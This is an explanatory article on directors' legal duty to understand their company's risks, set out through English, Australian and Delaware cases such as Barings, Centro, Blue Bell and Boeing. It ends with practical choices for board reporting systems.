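# Directors' duty to inform themselves of a company's true risk position

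## What company law asks directors to know

Company directors have a legal duty to inform themselves about the risks their company runs, to understand what they learn and to act on it. English, Australian and American judges have defined that duty over about a century, mostly in lawsuits that followed a collapse or a scandal. Carillion, a British construction and services company, failed in January 2018 with liabilities of nearly £7 billion, according to Jones (2026), *FCA fines former Carillion CEO £238,000*. For the year to July 2017, its chief executive, Richard Howson, knew of serious financial trouble in the UK construction business but told neither the board nor its audit committee, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Former chief executive of Carillion plc drops legal challenge*. Two finance directors also knew and did not alert the board, and the company eventually wrote £845 million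 off the value of its long-term contracts, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA fines former finance directors £370,000*.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, fined Howson £237,700. It fined the two finance directors £232,800 and £138,900, as reported in Bloomberg's *UK FCA Fines Two Former Finance Directors of Carillion* (2026). All three men were fined for their part in misleading investors. Company law separately governs what the directors who were told nothing should have found out for themselves.

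A board of directors manages a company's business or, in larger companies, directs the people who do. Executive directors also run the company day to day. Carillion had two, the chief executive and the finance director. Non-executive directors only supervise, so they depend on the executives for most of what they know. All directors need to know the company's risk position, which covers what could seriously harm the company, how likely and how large each harm is, and how well the company controls it. The risks include financial ones, such as debt that falls due next spring, and non-financial ones, such as an unsafe product or a licence that a regulator may withdraw. Linwood (2026), in *Star Entertainment Group judgment*, advises Australian directors to govern non-financial risks as rigorously as financial ones.

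### From City Equitable to section 174

For much of the twentieth century, English judges asked little of directors. The leading case concerned the City Equitable Fire Insurance Company, which collapsed in 1922 after losing £1.2 million through failed investments and the frauds of its chairman, Gerard Lee Bevan, who went to prison. The liquidator, whose job was to wind up the company and collect its assets, sued the other directors for negligence. They included Lord Ribblesdale, whom Martin Vander Weyer, in the *Spectator*, calls "perhaps the ultimate example of a 'lord on the board'".

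Mr Justice Romer based his 1925 decision in *Re City Equitable Fire Insurance Co* on three propositions. A director had to show only the skill that could reasonably be expected of someone with his knowledge and experience, so a director of a life insurer did not need the skill of an actuary. He did not owe the company continuous attention, because his duties were intermittent and performed at board meetings, which he ought to attend when reasonably able. He could also leave suitable work to the company's officials and trust them to do it honestly, unless he had grounds for suspicion.

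Lawyers call the first proposition a subjective standard because it depends on the individual director's own knowledge and experience. The less a director understood about insurance, the less a court could blame him for failing to notice a problem, so a board had no legal reason to prefer an expert to someone who knew little about the business. Romer did find some of the City Equitable directors negligent, but they paid nothing because a clause in the company's articles, its internal constitution, excused them. Parliament has since outlawed such clauses in Britain, though a company may still buy insurance for its directors.

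Judges raised the standard gradually. In *Dorchester Finance v Stebbing*, two non-executive directors, both with accountancy experience, had signed blank cheques that an executive director later countersigned. Mr Justice Foster held all three negligent and drew no distinction in principle between the duties of executives and non-executives. The larger change came through insolvency law. In 1986 Parliament created liability for wrongful trading, which means letting a company keep trading after its directors knew or should have known that insolvency was unavoidable. The test for what a director should have known was partly objective, based on what a reasonable person in the same post would have known.

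Lord Justice Hoffmann carried that test over to directors' general duty of care in *Re D'Jan of London* (1994). Mr D'Jan ran a small company and signed, without reading it, an insurance form that his broker had filled in. The form wrongly stated that he had never been a director of a company that went into liquidation. When fire destroyed £174,000 of stock at the company's premises, the insurer refused to pay. The company was by then insolvent, and its liquidator sued Mr D'Jan.

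D'Jan's lawyer argued that busy directors often sign forms without reading them. Hoffmann accepted that they do, but still held that D'Jan had been negligent. He did not say that directors must read every page they sign, and a director who signs sixty pages of legal prose on a solicitor's assurance that it reflects the board's instructions may well have an excuse. But this form was short, and D'Jan could answer its few questions better than anybody else.

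Hoffmann limited D'Jan's liability under a statutory power to excuse, wholly or in part, a director who has acted honestly and reasonably. D'Jan owned 99 of the company's 100 shares, and the company was prosperous when he signed, so the money he foreseeably put at risk was his own and his wife's. The company owed him £102,913. Hoffmann let him keep what he had already received as a creditor but made him give up any further payment, which at that point meant 20p in the pound, or about £20,600.

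Parliament put the D'Jan standard into the *Companies Act 2006*. Under section 174, in the part of the Act headed *A company's directors*, a director must show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person who has two sets of attributes:

- the general knowledge, skill and experience that one may reasonably expect of a person carrying out that director's functions in relation to that company;
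- the general knowledge, skill and experience that the director actually has.

The explanatory note to *Section 174* calls the first test objective and the second subjective. The first sets a minimum that inexperience does not lower. The second can only raise the standard, so a banker on a retailer's board has to apply a banker's expertise to the retailer's loans. Because the minimum depends on the director's functions, a finance director has to know more about the accounts than a non-executive does. Directors can no longer plead, as Romer's propositions allowed, that the company could have expected only ignorance of them.

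Australian law sets a similar standard in different words. Section 180(1) of the *Corporations Act 2001* (AustLII, 2001) requires directors and other officers to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use as an officer of a company "in the corporation's circumstances", holding the same office with the same responsibilities. It has no separate limb for personal expertise, but the office and the company's circumstances shape the standard much as a director's "functions" do in England.

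A March 2026 judgment shows how much the law's expectations depend on a person's office. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, had sued the whole former board of The Star Entertainment Group, a casino operator, over its dealings with gambling promoters who had alleged criminal links and over disguised card payments. Justice Lee held that the chief executive and the chief legal and risk officer had breached section 180(1), in part because they had not properly informed the board of material risks. The case against the non-executives failed because, according to Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, the information they had did not trigger a duty to enquire further. Justice Lee also confirmed that Australian judges have not settled on one objective standard for all non-executives, because companies differ too much. Both executives are appealing,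 but ASIC has not appealed the result on the non-executives.

### The business judgment rule

Any test of reasonable care tempts courts to judge a decision by its bad outcome. The main protection against this is the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess an informed decision that directors made honestly for the company. In Delaware, the US state where many large companies incorporate, the rule is a presumption. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls it the centrepiece of the state's corporate law. A court will leave a decision alone, even if it proved unwise, if a majority of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and the board took it with due care and in good faith.

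Australia has a statutory business judgment rule in section 180(2) of the Corporations Act. It protects directors who made a judgment in good faith for a proper purpose, had no material personal interest in it, and rationally believed that it was in the company's best interests. They must also have informed themselves about the subject "to the extent they reasonably believe to be appropriate". Directors therefore have some room to decide when their information is good enough, provided their belief is reasonable. English statute contains no such rule, but Romer's remark that directors are not liable for mere errors of judgment is still a fair guide to how English judges approach commercial decisions.

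Delaware directors need only review information that is material to the decision, but they should review it critically. Judges look at how much time the directors had, what they read, how hard they questioned it and whether they took expert advice. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing group, had approved its sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the merger agreement. Nobody proved that they were dishonest, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that they had lost the protection of the business judgment rule because they did not know enough about what they were selling.

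The rule also does not protect a director who never made a decision. Star's former chief executive invoked it over the gambling promoters, but Lee rejected the defence because the chief executive's own evidence showed that he had not considered the matter. A board that learns of a risk, weighs it and accepts it has a good defence in all three places, but a board that never heard of the risk cannot use the rule and must argue that its ignorance was reasonable.

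### Why Delaware suits turn on loyalty

In Delaware that argument is much easier to win. Directors there owe a duty of care, to act with the skill and diligence a reasonable director would show in that post, and a duty of loyalty, to act in good faith for the company. But a court will not award damages for every lapse of care. It normally asks whether the director was grossly negligent, which is a demanding test in company cases. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2026), ruling for the aircraft maker's directors in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, repeats the formula that gross negligence "requires conduct akin to recklessness".

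*Van Gorkom* still alarmed companies, because it meant that honest directors could owe large damages for one hurried meeting. Delaware's legislature responded by allowing companies to put exculpation clauses in their charters, which free directors from paying damages for careless, but not disloyal, conduct. *Cooking Caremark?*, a law review article, attributes the statute partly to a perceived crisis in directors' insurance and describes the clauses as now ubiquitous. They closely resemble the clause that saved the City Equitable directors, a type England had banned decades before Delaware allowed it.

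Under section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a charter clause cannot remove a director's liability for breach of the duty of loyalty, acts or omissions not in good faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or a transaction that brought the director an improper personal benefit. Since 2022 companies have been able to extend the protection to senior officers, but for officers it does not apply when the company sues or when a shareholder sues on its behalf. A chief executive who is also a director may therefore have full protection from damages for carelessness as a director, but can still owe them to the company for gross negligence as chief executive.

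In practice, a shareholder who wants money from non-executive directors therefore has to plead disloyalty. Some of these claims concern self-dealing, where a director or controlling shareholder stood on both sides of a transaction. Delaware's legislature made such claims harder to win in 2025 by creating safe harbours for transactions that follow specified approval procedures, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the change in February 2026 (WilmerHale, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*, 2026). Other claims allege bad faith, which matters more for ignorance of risk. A director who knowingly ignores her duties is disloyal even if she gains nothing by it. This is the basis of Delaware's oversight duty, from the 1996 *Caremark* case, which requires directors to try in good faith to set up reporting on serious risks and to monitor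 it.

Suppose a non-executive director skims a report and misses a paragraph that any reasonable director would have noticed, and the company loses heavily as a result. In England, she has breached section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 and may have to make good the loss, unless the court excuses her. In Australia, the regulator, ASIC, could seek a penalty against her. In Delaware, a judge would probably find no gross negligence, and even if there were any, the company's exculpation clause would usually protect her from damages. To make her pay personally, a plaintiff would have to show that she knew she was failing to do her job.

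The State of Delaware defends this leniency by arguing that rational shareholders would not want directors to avoid good risks for fear of a lawsuit. The argument has some force, particularly for investors who spread their money over many companies and can absorb one failure. It is weaker for creditors and for people whom the company's products may injure, since neither group chose the clause.

### Who can sue, and for what

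Directors owe these duties to the company, as section 170 of the British Act states, so ordinarily only the company can sue. Boards seldom sue their own members. Claims tend to come after a change of control, from a liquidator once the company has failed, or from a shareholder who brings the company's claim on its behalf, known as a derivative claim. In Britain, shareholders can do this only in certain circumstances and need the court's permission to continue, according to guidance from the Chartered Governance Institute. Australia is unusual in letting a public regulator enforce the duty of care without waiting for the company to fail or a shareholder to act.

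| | Standard of care | Who can sue | What a director can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Reasonable director in that post, raised by the director's own skill | Company; liquidator; shareholder by derivative claim. The government can seek disqualification | Compensation for the company's loss; the right to be a director, for up to 15 years |
| Australia | Reasonable person in the same office, in that company's circumstances | Company; liquidator; ASIC; shareholder by derivative claim | Compensation; a civil penalty; the right to manage companies |
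| Delaware | Gross negligence | Company; bankruptcy trustee; shareholder by derivative claim. No regulator enforces the duty | Usually no damages for carelessness; full damages for disloyalty or bad faith |

Directors can owe large sums under English law. After the 2024 judgment against former directors of BHS, a failed department store chain, Clifford Chance's *BHS* (2024) warned that a court will not cap what directors owe at their insurance cover or at what they can afford, and that honesty does not excuse incompetence. Delaware claims that get past the early stages can also be worth a great deal. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued the board for bad faith failures of oversight. In March 2022 the court approved a settlement that brought Boeing $237.5 million and committed it to finding at least three directors with experience in aviation,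 engineering or product safety.

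## Understanding the business and reading the accounts

Company law does not require most directors to have the specialist experience that Boeing agreed to look for, but every director must personally know what the company does, how it makes money and what its accounts show. Directors can leave much of the work to bookkeepers, auditors and managers, but those who also left understanding the company to others have lost in court.

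### The least a director must do

Lillian Pritchard sat on the board of Pritchard & Baird, a family company in New Jersey, from its foundation in 1959 until the day before it filed for bankruptcy in December 1975. The company was a reinsurance broker. It found insurers willing to take on part of another insurer's risk, passed premiums and loss payments between them, and kept a commission. Most of the money in its bank account was therefore owed to its customers.

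Her husband, who ran the company, mixed that money with the company's own, against the custom of the trade. During each year he paid himself "loans", which he cleared from the profits at the year end. When their sons, Charles Jr and William, took over, they kept up the loans and stopped clearing them. According to the trial judgment, the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1978), William ended up with $5.48 million more than he was entitled to and Charles Jr with $4.39 million. The annual accounts ran to three or four pages, and they recorded what was happening:

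| Year to 31 January | Taken by Charles Jr | Taken by William | Working capital deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $230,932 | $207,329 | $389,022 |
| 1973 | $1,899,288 | $1,752,318 | $3,506,460 |
| 1975 | $4,373,928 | $5,417,388 | $10,176,419 |

A working capital deficit is the amount by which a company's short-term debts exceed its cash and other assets it can soon turn into cash. In each of these years the deficit was close to the total the two sons had taken, so a reader could see both the deficit and its cause. Judge Stanton, who tried the case, thought anyone with the slightest knowledge of the business would have seen from "a brief glance" that the sons were stealing.

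Mrs Pritchard never looked at the company's accounts, and nobody sent them to her. Charles Jr had given instructions that they should go only to him, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), and the board's minutes contain no discussion of the loans or of the company's finances. The trial judge, Stanton, accepted that she did not know what her sons were doing and did not intend to cheat anyone. He still held her negligent, because a director had at least to ask for the annual accounts, read them and respond to what they showed.

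She died before the trial, and her estate's lawyers argued that she had been a simple housewife who joined the board as a favour to her family. Stanton called the argument unintentionally sexist and said an average housewife could do the job perfectly well if she gave it reasonable attention. The lawyers also pointed to her age, her grief after her husband's death, her drinking and her domineering sons, but Stanton found no proof that she had ever become incompetent. He also did not accept that the law recognises a "figurehead" director who holds the post without its duties.

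A negligent director is liable only for losses that proper care would have prevented, and causation was the weaker part of the case against her. Stanton thought the sons could hardly have resisted a moderately firm objection, but he had also described them as almost devoid of self-restraint or business morality, and such men might well have ignored their mother. She had other means of stopping them. After her husband died in 1973, she was the largest shareholder, with 48% of the stock. New Jersey Business Litigation's *Director and Officer Liability* (2020) explains that a director who discovers illegal conduct must object, and may also have to take legal advice, resign or take other reasonable steps to prevent it.

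The award against her estate was $10,355,736.91 plus interest. It covered the payments to her sons and smaller sums that went to her husband, his estate's taxes and her daughter. The estate also had to return $33,000 that she received. The state Supreme Court upheld her liability in 1981 and said that inexperienced directors must either "acquire the knowledge by inquiry, or refuse to act".

### Profits that did not fit the business

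The Pritchard accounts were accurate, so reading them would have exposed the sons. At Barings, then Britain's oldest investment bank, the reported figures were false and made the bank look better than it was. Directors could have detected this only by understanding the trade behind the figures.

Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, supposedly ran a "switching" business in derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows the price of something else, such as a share index. Switching means buying a contract on one exchange while selling its equivalent on another where the price is slightly higher. A price movement that loses money on one exchange should earn about as much on the other, so the risk ought to be low. The trader keeps only the small difference in price, so the profit on each trade ought to be modest.

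Leeson reported unusually high profits, which made up a substantial part of the group's total. He also kept asking London for cash, which he said he needed for margin, the deposits that exchanges demand from traders. The University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties* puts the transfers at £300 million. The Independent, reporting the findings of inspectors in Singapore, put the money sent to cover his losses at £760 million. His switching business actually lost about £827 million, which destroyed Barings in February 1995, and the Dutch group ING bought the bank for £1.

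Even without suspecting fraud, a director who understood switching had reason to be puzzled, because a low-risk trade was earning too much and matched positions should not have consumed so much cash. The Singapore inspectors thought that until February 1995 the group could probably still have averted collapse, since losses at the end of January were only a quarter of the final figure. They said that Barings should have begun a thorough investigation of the funding requests in June 1994.

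The British government asked the High Court to disqualify three senior directors, Andrew Tuckey, Ronald Baker and Anthony Gamby. It had to show that their conduct made them unfit to manage a company, but not that they had caused a loss. Mr Justice Jonathan Parker found that the three had left Leeson in charge of both trading and the back office, which records and settles trades, and that nobody had objectively assessed his activities or challenged his requests for money. Parker banned Tuckey from being a director for four years, Gamby for five and Baker for six, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

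His judgment, *In Re Barings Plc*, usually cited as *Re Barings (No 5)*, dates from November 1998 and appeared in the law reports in 1999. It contains three propositions about directors' duties:

1. Directors, together and individually, have a continuing duty to acquire and maintain enough knowledge and understanding of the business to do their job properly.
2. They may delegate work to people below them and trust those people to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise what they have delegated.
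3. No universal rule fixes how much supervision is enough. It depends on the facts, including the director's own role in management.

Directors' duty to supervise the people they delegate to depends on their duty to understand the business. Parker called it a truism that a manager who does not understand a business cannot take informed decisions about it. Such a manager also cannot tell whether the person running it deserves his trust. Barings' directors were entitled to delegate the trading, but they did not know enough about switching to see that Leeson's results needed an explanation.

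The third proposition gives directors limited guidance, but it ties the standard to the job the director held. Parker refused to let a director who had failed in one post escape a ban by showing that he could have managed an easier one. The University of Zurich adds that pay also counts, since a court may reasonably expect more of a highly paid director.

### Centro's missing debt

Centro's directors had a better opportunity than either of those boards, because they had the accounts in front of them and already knew the facts the accounts left out. Centro was an Australian shopping-centre business with two listed arms, Centro Properties Group and Centro Retail Group. On 6 September 2007 its directors approved the accounts for the year to 30 June. They resolved that the accounts gave a true and fair view and that the group would be able to pay its debts as they fell due.

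Accounts classify debts by when the company must pay them. A current liability is, broadly, one that falls due within twelve months of the balance sheet date, or one whose payment the company has no unconditional right to defer for that long. All other liabilities are non-current. Centro Properties reported A$1,097 million of current borrowings when the true figure was A$2,611 million, so it had classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as non-current. Centro Retail reported no current borrowings when it had A$598 million. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), in which ASIC sued seven directors and the chief financial officer.

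The second omission concerned guarantees that Centro Properties had given for about US$1.75 billion of an associated company's short-term debts between the balance sheet date and the board meeting. Centro would have to pay if the associate could not. Accounting rules required it to disclose an event of that size even after the year end. The notes to the accounts mentioned some guarantees, including one of A$2.6 million to a road traffic authority, but not these, and the directors' report stated that no other significant event had occurred since June.

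Justice Middleton found that the directors knew or should have known about these matters. In particular, they knew that large loans would soon mature. As Clayton Utz's *What does the Centro case mean for directors?* explains, a basic understanding of the term "current liability" should have led them to ask why the accounts did not show those loans as current. The notes to the accounts even set out the test for a current liability.

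### What moving the debt does to a balance sheet

Investors and lenders often use the current ratio, which is current assets divided by current liabilities, to judge whether a company can pay its debts over the next year. Current assets are cash and other assets the company expects to turn into cash within about a year. A ratio below 1 means the debts due in that period exceed the assets available to pay them.

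The liabilities in the table are Centro Properties' own figures, rounded to the nearest million, but the current assets of A$2,000 million are invented for illustration.

| A$ million | As published | Debt in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Current assets (invented) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Current borrowings | 1,097 | 2,611 |
| Other current liabilities | 657 | 657 |
| Total current liabilities | 1,753 | 3,268 |
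| Non-current liabilities | 2,846 | 1,332 |
| Total liabilities | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Current ratio | 1.14 | 0.61 |

In this example, correcting the error turns a surplus of about A$247 million over the coming year's debts into a shortfall of nearly A$1.3 billion. Total liabilities do not change, so a director who checked only how much the company owed would miss the error. The correction multiplies current liabilities by 1.86, which cuts the current ratio by 46% whatever figure is assumed for current assets. The published ratio would have had to be 1.86 for the corrected ratio to be 1.

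The effect on Centro Retail was more extreme. Its published current liabilities were A$87 million, and the correct total was A$685 million.

A director reading the published column should ask which loans the company must repay or replace before the following June, and whether this line includes all of them. If the line is A$1.5 billion short, the director should find out where the money will come from and what happens if the banks refuse to lend again. The director should ask similar questions about the guarantees. The ratio excludes them because Centro would owe the money only if its associate failed to pay, but they could make the shortfall far worse.

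In December 2007, Centro Properties announced that it was still negotiating to refinance A$1.3 billion of debt, cut its earnings forecast by about 13% and said it would pay no half-year distribution. Its securities, which had closed at A$5.70 before trading stopped, closed at A$1.36 on the day of the announcement.

### Why relying on others did not help

Centro's directors had taken many of the precautions that good boards take, with qualified finance staff, an audit committee and PricewaterhouseCoopers as auditor. ASIC did not suggest that the directors had any reason to distrust these people, and Middleton described the directors as "intelligent, experienced and conscientious".

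Middleton agreed that directors may rely on others, a subject on which Australian law has detailed statutory rules, but he objected to using reliance as a substitute for a task that Parliament had given to the directors themselves. The Corporations Act requires directors to declare their own opinion on whether the accounts comply with the law and whether the company can pay its debts. The chief executive and the finance chief must sign a declaration first, but Middleton held that this adds to the directors' responsibility without replacing it. Each director had to read the accounts and compare them with what he already knew about the company, a comparison the auditor could not make for him.

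An earlier stock exchange filing had shown all of Centro Properties' borrowings as non-current. Management and the auditors then moved A$1,097 million of them to current, but missed another A$1.5 billion that should also have been moved. A director who knew when the loans matured could have seen that the correction was incomplete.

All seven directors had therefore breached their duty of care and a separate duty to take all reasonable steps to secure compliance with the financial reporting rules. The chief financial officer had admitted breaching his own duty of care. Middleton set light penalties in a later judgment. He fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the chief financial officer from managing companies for two years. The non-executive directors' only sanction was the public finding that they had broken the law.

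### How much a lay director must understand

The directors' lawyers warned that such a standard would empty Australia's boardrooms overnight. Boards need accountants, but they also need people who know about property, marketing or engineering, and few of those people will accept a post that makes them answerable for a mistake their auditors missed.

Middleton replied that the law does not expect "infinite knowledge or ability". Directors need not keep the books, check the calculations or master the accounting standards, and an honest mistake is not in itself negligence. But they do need to be able to read accounts, which includes knowing the difference between current and non-current debts and knowing that some events after the year end require disclosure. He also doubted that directors would leave. The posts carried prestige and good pay, and at Centro the chairman received A$376,050 a year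 and the other non-executives A$115,000 or more.

Earlier Australian judges had refused to lower the standard for people without a business education. One made no allowance for a director who had left school at 14 and worked mainly as a market gardener. Another case concerned an organisation with at least A$131 million of liabilities. Justice Tadgell thought any adult of normal intelligence who knew its general activities could have understood the main points of its accounts in half an hour.

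The rule was easy to apply in Centro because the directors had business and financial experience. One of the non-executives had been the chief financial officer of a large listed company, and another had run a funds management business. Their own expert witness, an experienced auditor, raised a stronger objection when he testified that it would be "rare indeed" for non-executives or audit committee members to spot a failure to comply with accounting policies. If he was right, the court was asking for more than careful directors normally achieve. Middleton treated normal practice as relevant but not decisive, and he endorsed an earlier judge's view that the standard should reflect what the community expects of directors.

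A New Zealand court had reached the opposite result a year earlier on what looked like similar facts. Feltex, a carpet maker, had also classified a current bank loan as non-current and failed to disclose that it had breached the loan's terms. Its directors had hired Ernst & Young to guide the company through a change of accounting standards. Judge Doogue cleared them of criminal charges and called the idea that they should have done the analysis themselves "utterly unrealistic".

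Middleton answered that ASIC was not asking Centro's directors to do any such thing, and the two cases do differ. Feltex's error involved a strict new test that even its specialist advisers had misapplied. Centro's directors knew that the loans were about to mature and only had to notice that the balance sheet misclassified them. A lay director who had no such knowledge, and who missed an error that depended on the details of a technical standard, would have a much stronger defence.

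## Setting up reports that carry serious risks to the board

Centro's directors knew when the company's loans fell due, but most directors depend on someone inside the company to tell them such things. A manager with bad news may hope to fix the problem first, or may not realise that the board would want to hear it. A careful board therefore decides in advance what must be reported to it, by whom and how quickly. The best-known law on boards that don't do this comes from Delaware.

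### Two ways to breach the oversight duty

Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must satisfy itself, in good faith, that the company's reporting system will routinely bring it the right information in good time. He left the system's level of detail to the board's business judgment, and he did not expect directors of a large company to know about everything in it. Only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would amount to bad faith.

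The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and stated two ways in which directors can breach the duty:

- they completely fail to set up any reporting system or controls;
- they set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so prevent themselves from learning of problems that need their attention.

Both failures amount to disloyalty, so an exculpation clause does not protect the directors. Both also require bad faith, so a board that set up a poor system but honestly thought it adequate has not broken the rule. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million in fines because its employees broke a federal law against money laundering. Its directors still won because they had approved policies, made particular departments responsible for compliance and received periodic reports.

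Other boards have had claims against them dismissed after worse events. Chief Justice Strine recounts in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) that a judge dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors although the company's failures had led to customers' deaths. General Motors had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the shareholders' real complaint was that it should have had a better one. Citigroup's directors won a similar dismissal after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages.

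### Blue Bell and the listeria tests

*Marchand* concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker. In early 2015 its products infected eight people with the bacterium listeria, and three of them died. The company recalled everything it had made, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran so short of cash that it had to sell an outside fund the right to buy 42% of the company.

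A shareholder obtained the board's minutes and sued. The case had not gone to trial, so Strine had to take the facts alleged in the complaint as true. According to the complaint, managers knew much more than the directors heard.

| Date | What managers learned | What the board heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | Federal and state inspectors repeatedly found hygiene faults, including condensation dripping into ice cream cartons | Nothing |
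| 2013 | Five positive tests for listeria | Nothing |
| 20 and 24 January 2014 | Two positive laboratory reports from the Oklahoma plant | Nothing at its meeting on 29 January |
| April 2014 | More listeria in Oklahoma, and three tests showing other bacteria far above legal limits | "A good report" from the state environmental regulator |
| September 2014 | Ten positive listeria tests over the year as a whole | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
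| 13–19 February 2015 | Texas health officials found listeria in Blue Bell samples, and so did the company's own swabs | Nothing at its meeting on 19 February |
| 23–25 February 2015 | The company began a limited recall | The recall, in its first discussion of the problem |

Even then the board left the response to management. A month later it passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive, and the company did not recall all its products until 20 April.

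The trial judge had dismissed the claim. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory and an outside auditor, government inspectors visited its plants, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. He concluded that the shareholder was complaining about a system that had worked badly, which is not enough under *Caremark*.

In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of a claim against Blue Bell's directors because the company's food safety controls operated only at management level. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time on its agenda for the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass safety reports up to it. Chief Justice Strine gave little weight to the board's briefings on operations, since managers probably mention some operational issue at every board meeting of any company. Blue Bell made essentially one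 product, so food safety was "mission critical", and a board that had made no effort to hear about it could be acting in bad faith.

The trial judge looked at the whole company and found a reporting system, but the Supreme Court found none because it looked at what reached the directors. The Supreme Court's reading fits Allen's purpose better, since he was concerned with whether information would reach the board. But its test is easy to pass. If Blue Bell's directors had put food safety on the agenda every quarter and heard the same two favorable remarks, they would have had a much better chance of getting the case dismissed.

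### Boeing's crashes and the settlement

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied the rule to a much larger company. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. They alleged that the board had no system for hearing about aeroplane safety, and that after the first crash it knowingly ignored an obvious warning. The directors asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to dismiss the claim, arguing that company documents showed the structures that Blue Bell had lacked. Vice Chancellor Zurn allowed the claim to proceed on both grounds.

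*Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) places the decision in a series of product safety cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability. Still, the shareholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, explained that it would have been very difficult to show at trial that better oversight would have come early enough to prevent the Lion Air crash (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court*, 2022). He had a stronger case that the board should have acted between the two crashes, but the damages for that period would have been far smaller than the $20 billion or more that the 737 MAX had cost Boeing.

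The directors' insurers paid the whole $237.5 million, out of $550 million of available cover. The directors admitted no fault and paid nothing themselves. Two of the more than 96,000 shareholders who received notices objected, partly because they wanted the directors to contribute personally. Zurn replied that a trial might have led to a finding of liability but could not have produced the governance changes. She ranked both those changes and the money above any admission of fault.

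Besides adding a director with relevant expertise, the settlement required several changes to how safety information reaches the board:

- Only independent directors may sit on the board's Aerospace Safety Committee.
- The chief aerospace safety officer and the chief engineer must make sure that this committee hears about employees' safety complaints, safety orders from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and significant communications with it.
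- The chief aerospace safety officer must report to the full board at least twice a year.
- A neutral ombudsperson must take confidential concerns from employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf.
- The chief executive may not also chair the board.
- Executives' pay must take account of safety measures.

Boeing had to keep the ombudsperson programme for five years and the other measures for at least four. Counted from the court's approval, the four years ended in early 2026, so the board may now be free to change most of the measures.

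### Choosing how the information travels

Delaware judges let directors design their own reporting system. Blue Bell and Boeing show what the main choices involve.

**Full board or committee.** A committee can meet more often than the full board and go into more technical detail. According to Zurn, Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, about nine times a year, and all its members had expertise in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety. But the other directors may treat safety as the committee's job, even though they still vote on the budgets and production targets that affect it. Boeing's committee therefore reports to the full board, which also discusses aeroplane safety at every meeting. For a small company with one dangerous product, a fixed part of each board meeting may be enough.

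Regular reports show trends, and directors notice when one fails to arrive. A quarterly table of listeria tests would have shown Blue Bell's board that the number of positive results doubled between 2013 and 2014. But a quarterly report is too slow for an emergency, which should trigger its own report. Twelve days passed between Texas officials finding listeria in Blue Bell's products and the board first discussing it. Boeing's rule is that the board or its safety committee should learn of a significant safety incident within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable.

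An event trigger works best if the board defines it beforehand in terms that leave little to interpretation, such as any positive test on a finished product. If the rule covers only "serious" problems, the manager responsible for the problem decides whether it counts. A trigger can also be set too low, since directors who receive alerts every day will soon stop reading them. A company whose products can kill needs regular reports as well as alerts.

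Reports of serious risks can reach the board through the chief executive or directly from risk staff. The chief executive sees the whole business, is responsible for fixing the problem and can explain what a fix would cost. Directors who routinely bypass a chief executive may also weaken their authority. But the chief executive often has the most to lose from bad news. Carillion's chief executive kept what he knew from his board. At Blue Bell, Paul Kruse was both chief executive and, from 2014, chairman, and his cousin Greg Bridges ran operations. After the listeria outbreak, the board voted to replace Kruse as chairman but reversed the decision when he threatened to resign as chief executive.

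A second reporting line from the risk staff to the board makes it harder for one person to hold back a warning. The chief executive can still present the main report, while the head of safety reports separately and can speak to directors without the chief executive in the room. Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer has such a reporting line. Boeing also has an ombudsperson for employees who do not trust their managers, but these employees' concerns go first to the chief aerospace safety officer, not to the board.

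**Internal audit.** A report can mislead directors even if nobody lies, for example because a plant skipped some tests or a manager left out the worst site. Internal auditors can check whether the tests took place and whether the figures given to the board match the original records. They need to report to the board, and the managers they inspect should have no say over the auditors' pay or dismissal. Many internal auditors know accounting better than technical fields such as microbiology, so a board that wants them to check a technical risk may have to hire specialists to join them.

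Blue Bell paid an outside laboratory, which repeatedly found listeria, and an outside sanitation auditor, which apparently gave it a good result, but the board heard only about the audit. Outside experts are therefore most useful to directors when they send their full findings straight to the board.

A board can also recruit experts as directors. One objector to the Boeing settlement wanted the board to include a certified pilot. The settlement required three directors with relevant experience, and Zurn thought they would deal with the same problem. An expert director is more likely to notice that a reassuring answer makes no technical sense, but the other directors may then leave the subject to her. In England, section 174 would also hold her to a higher standard than the others.

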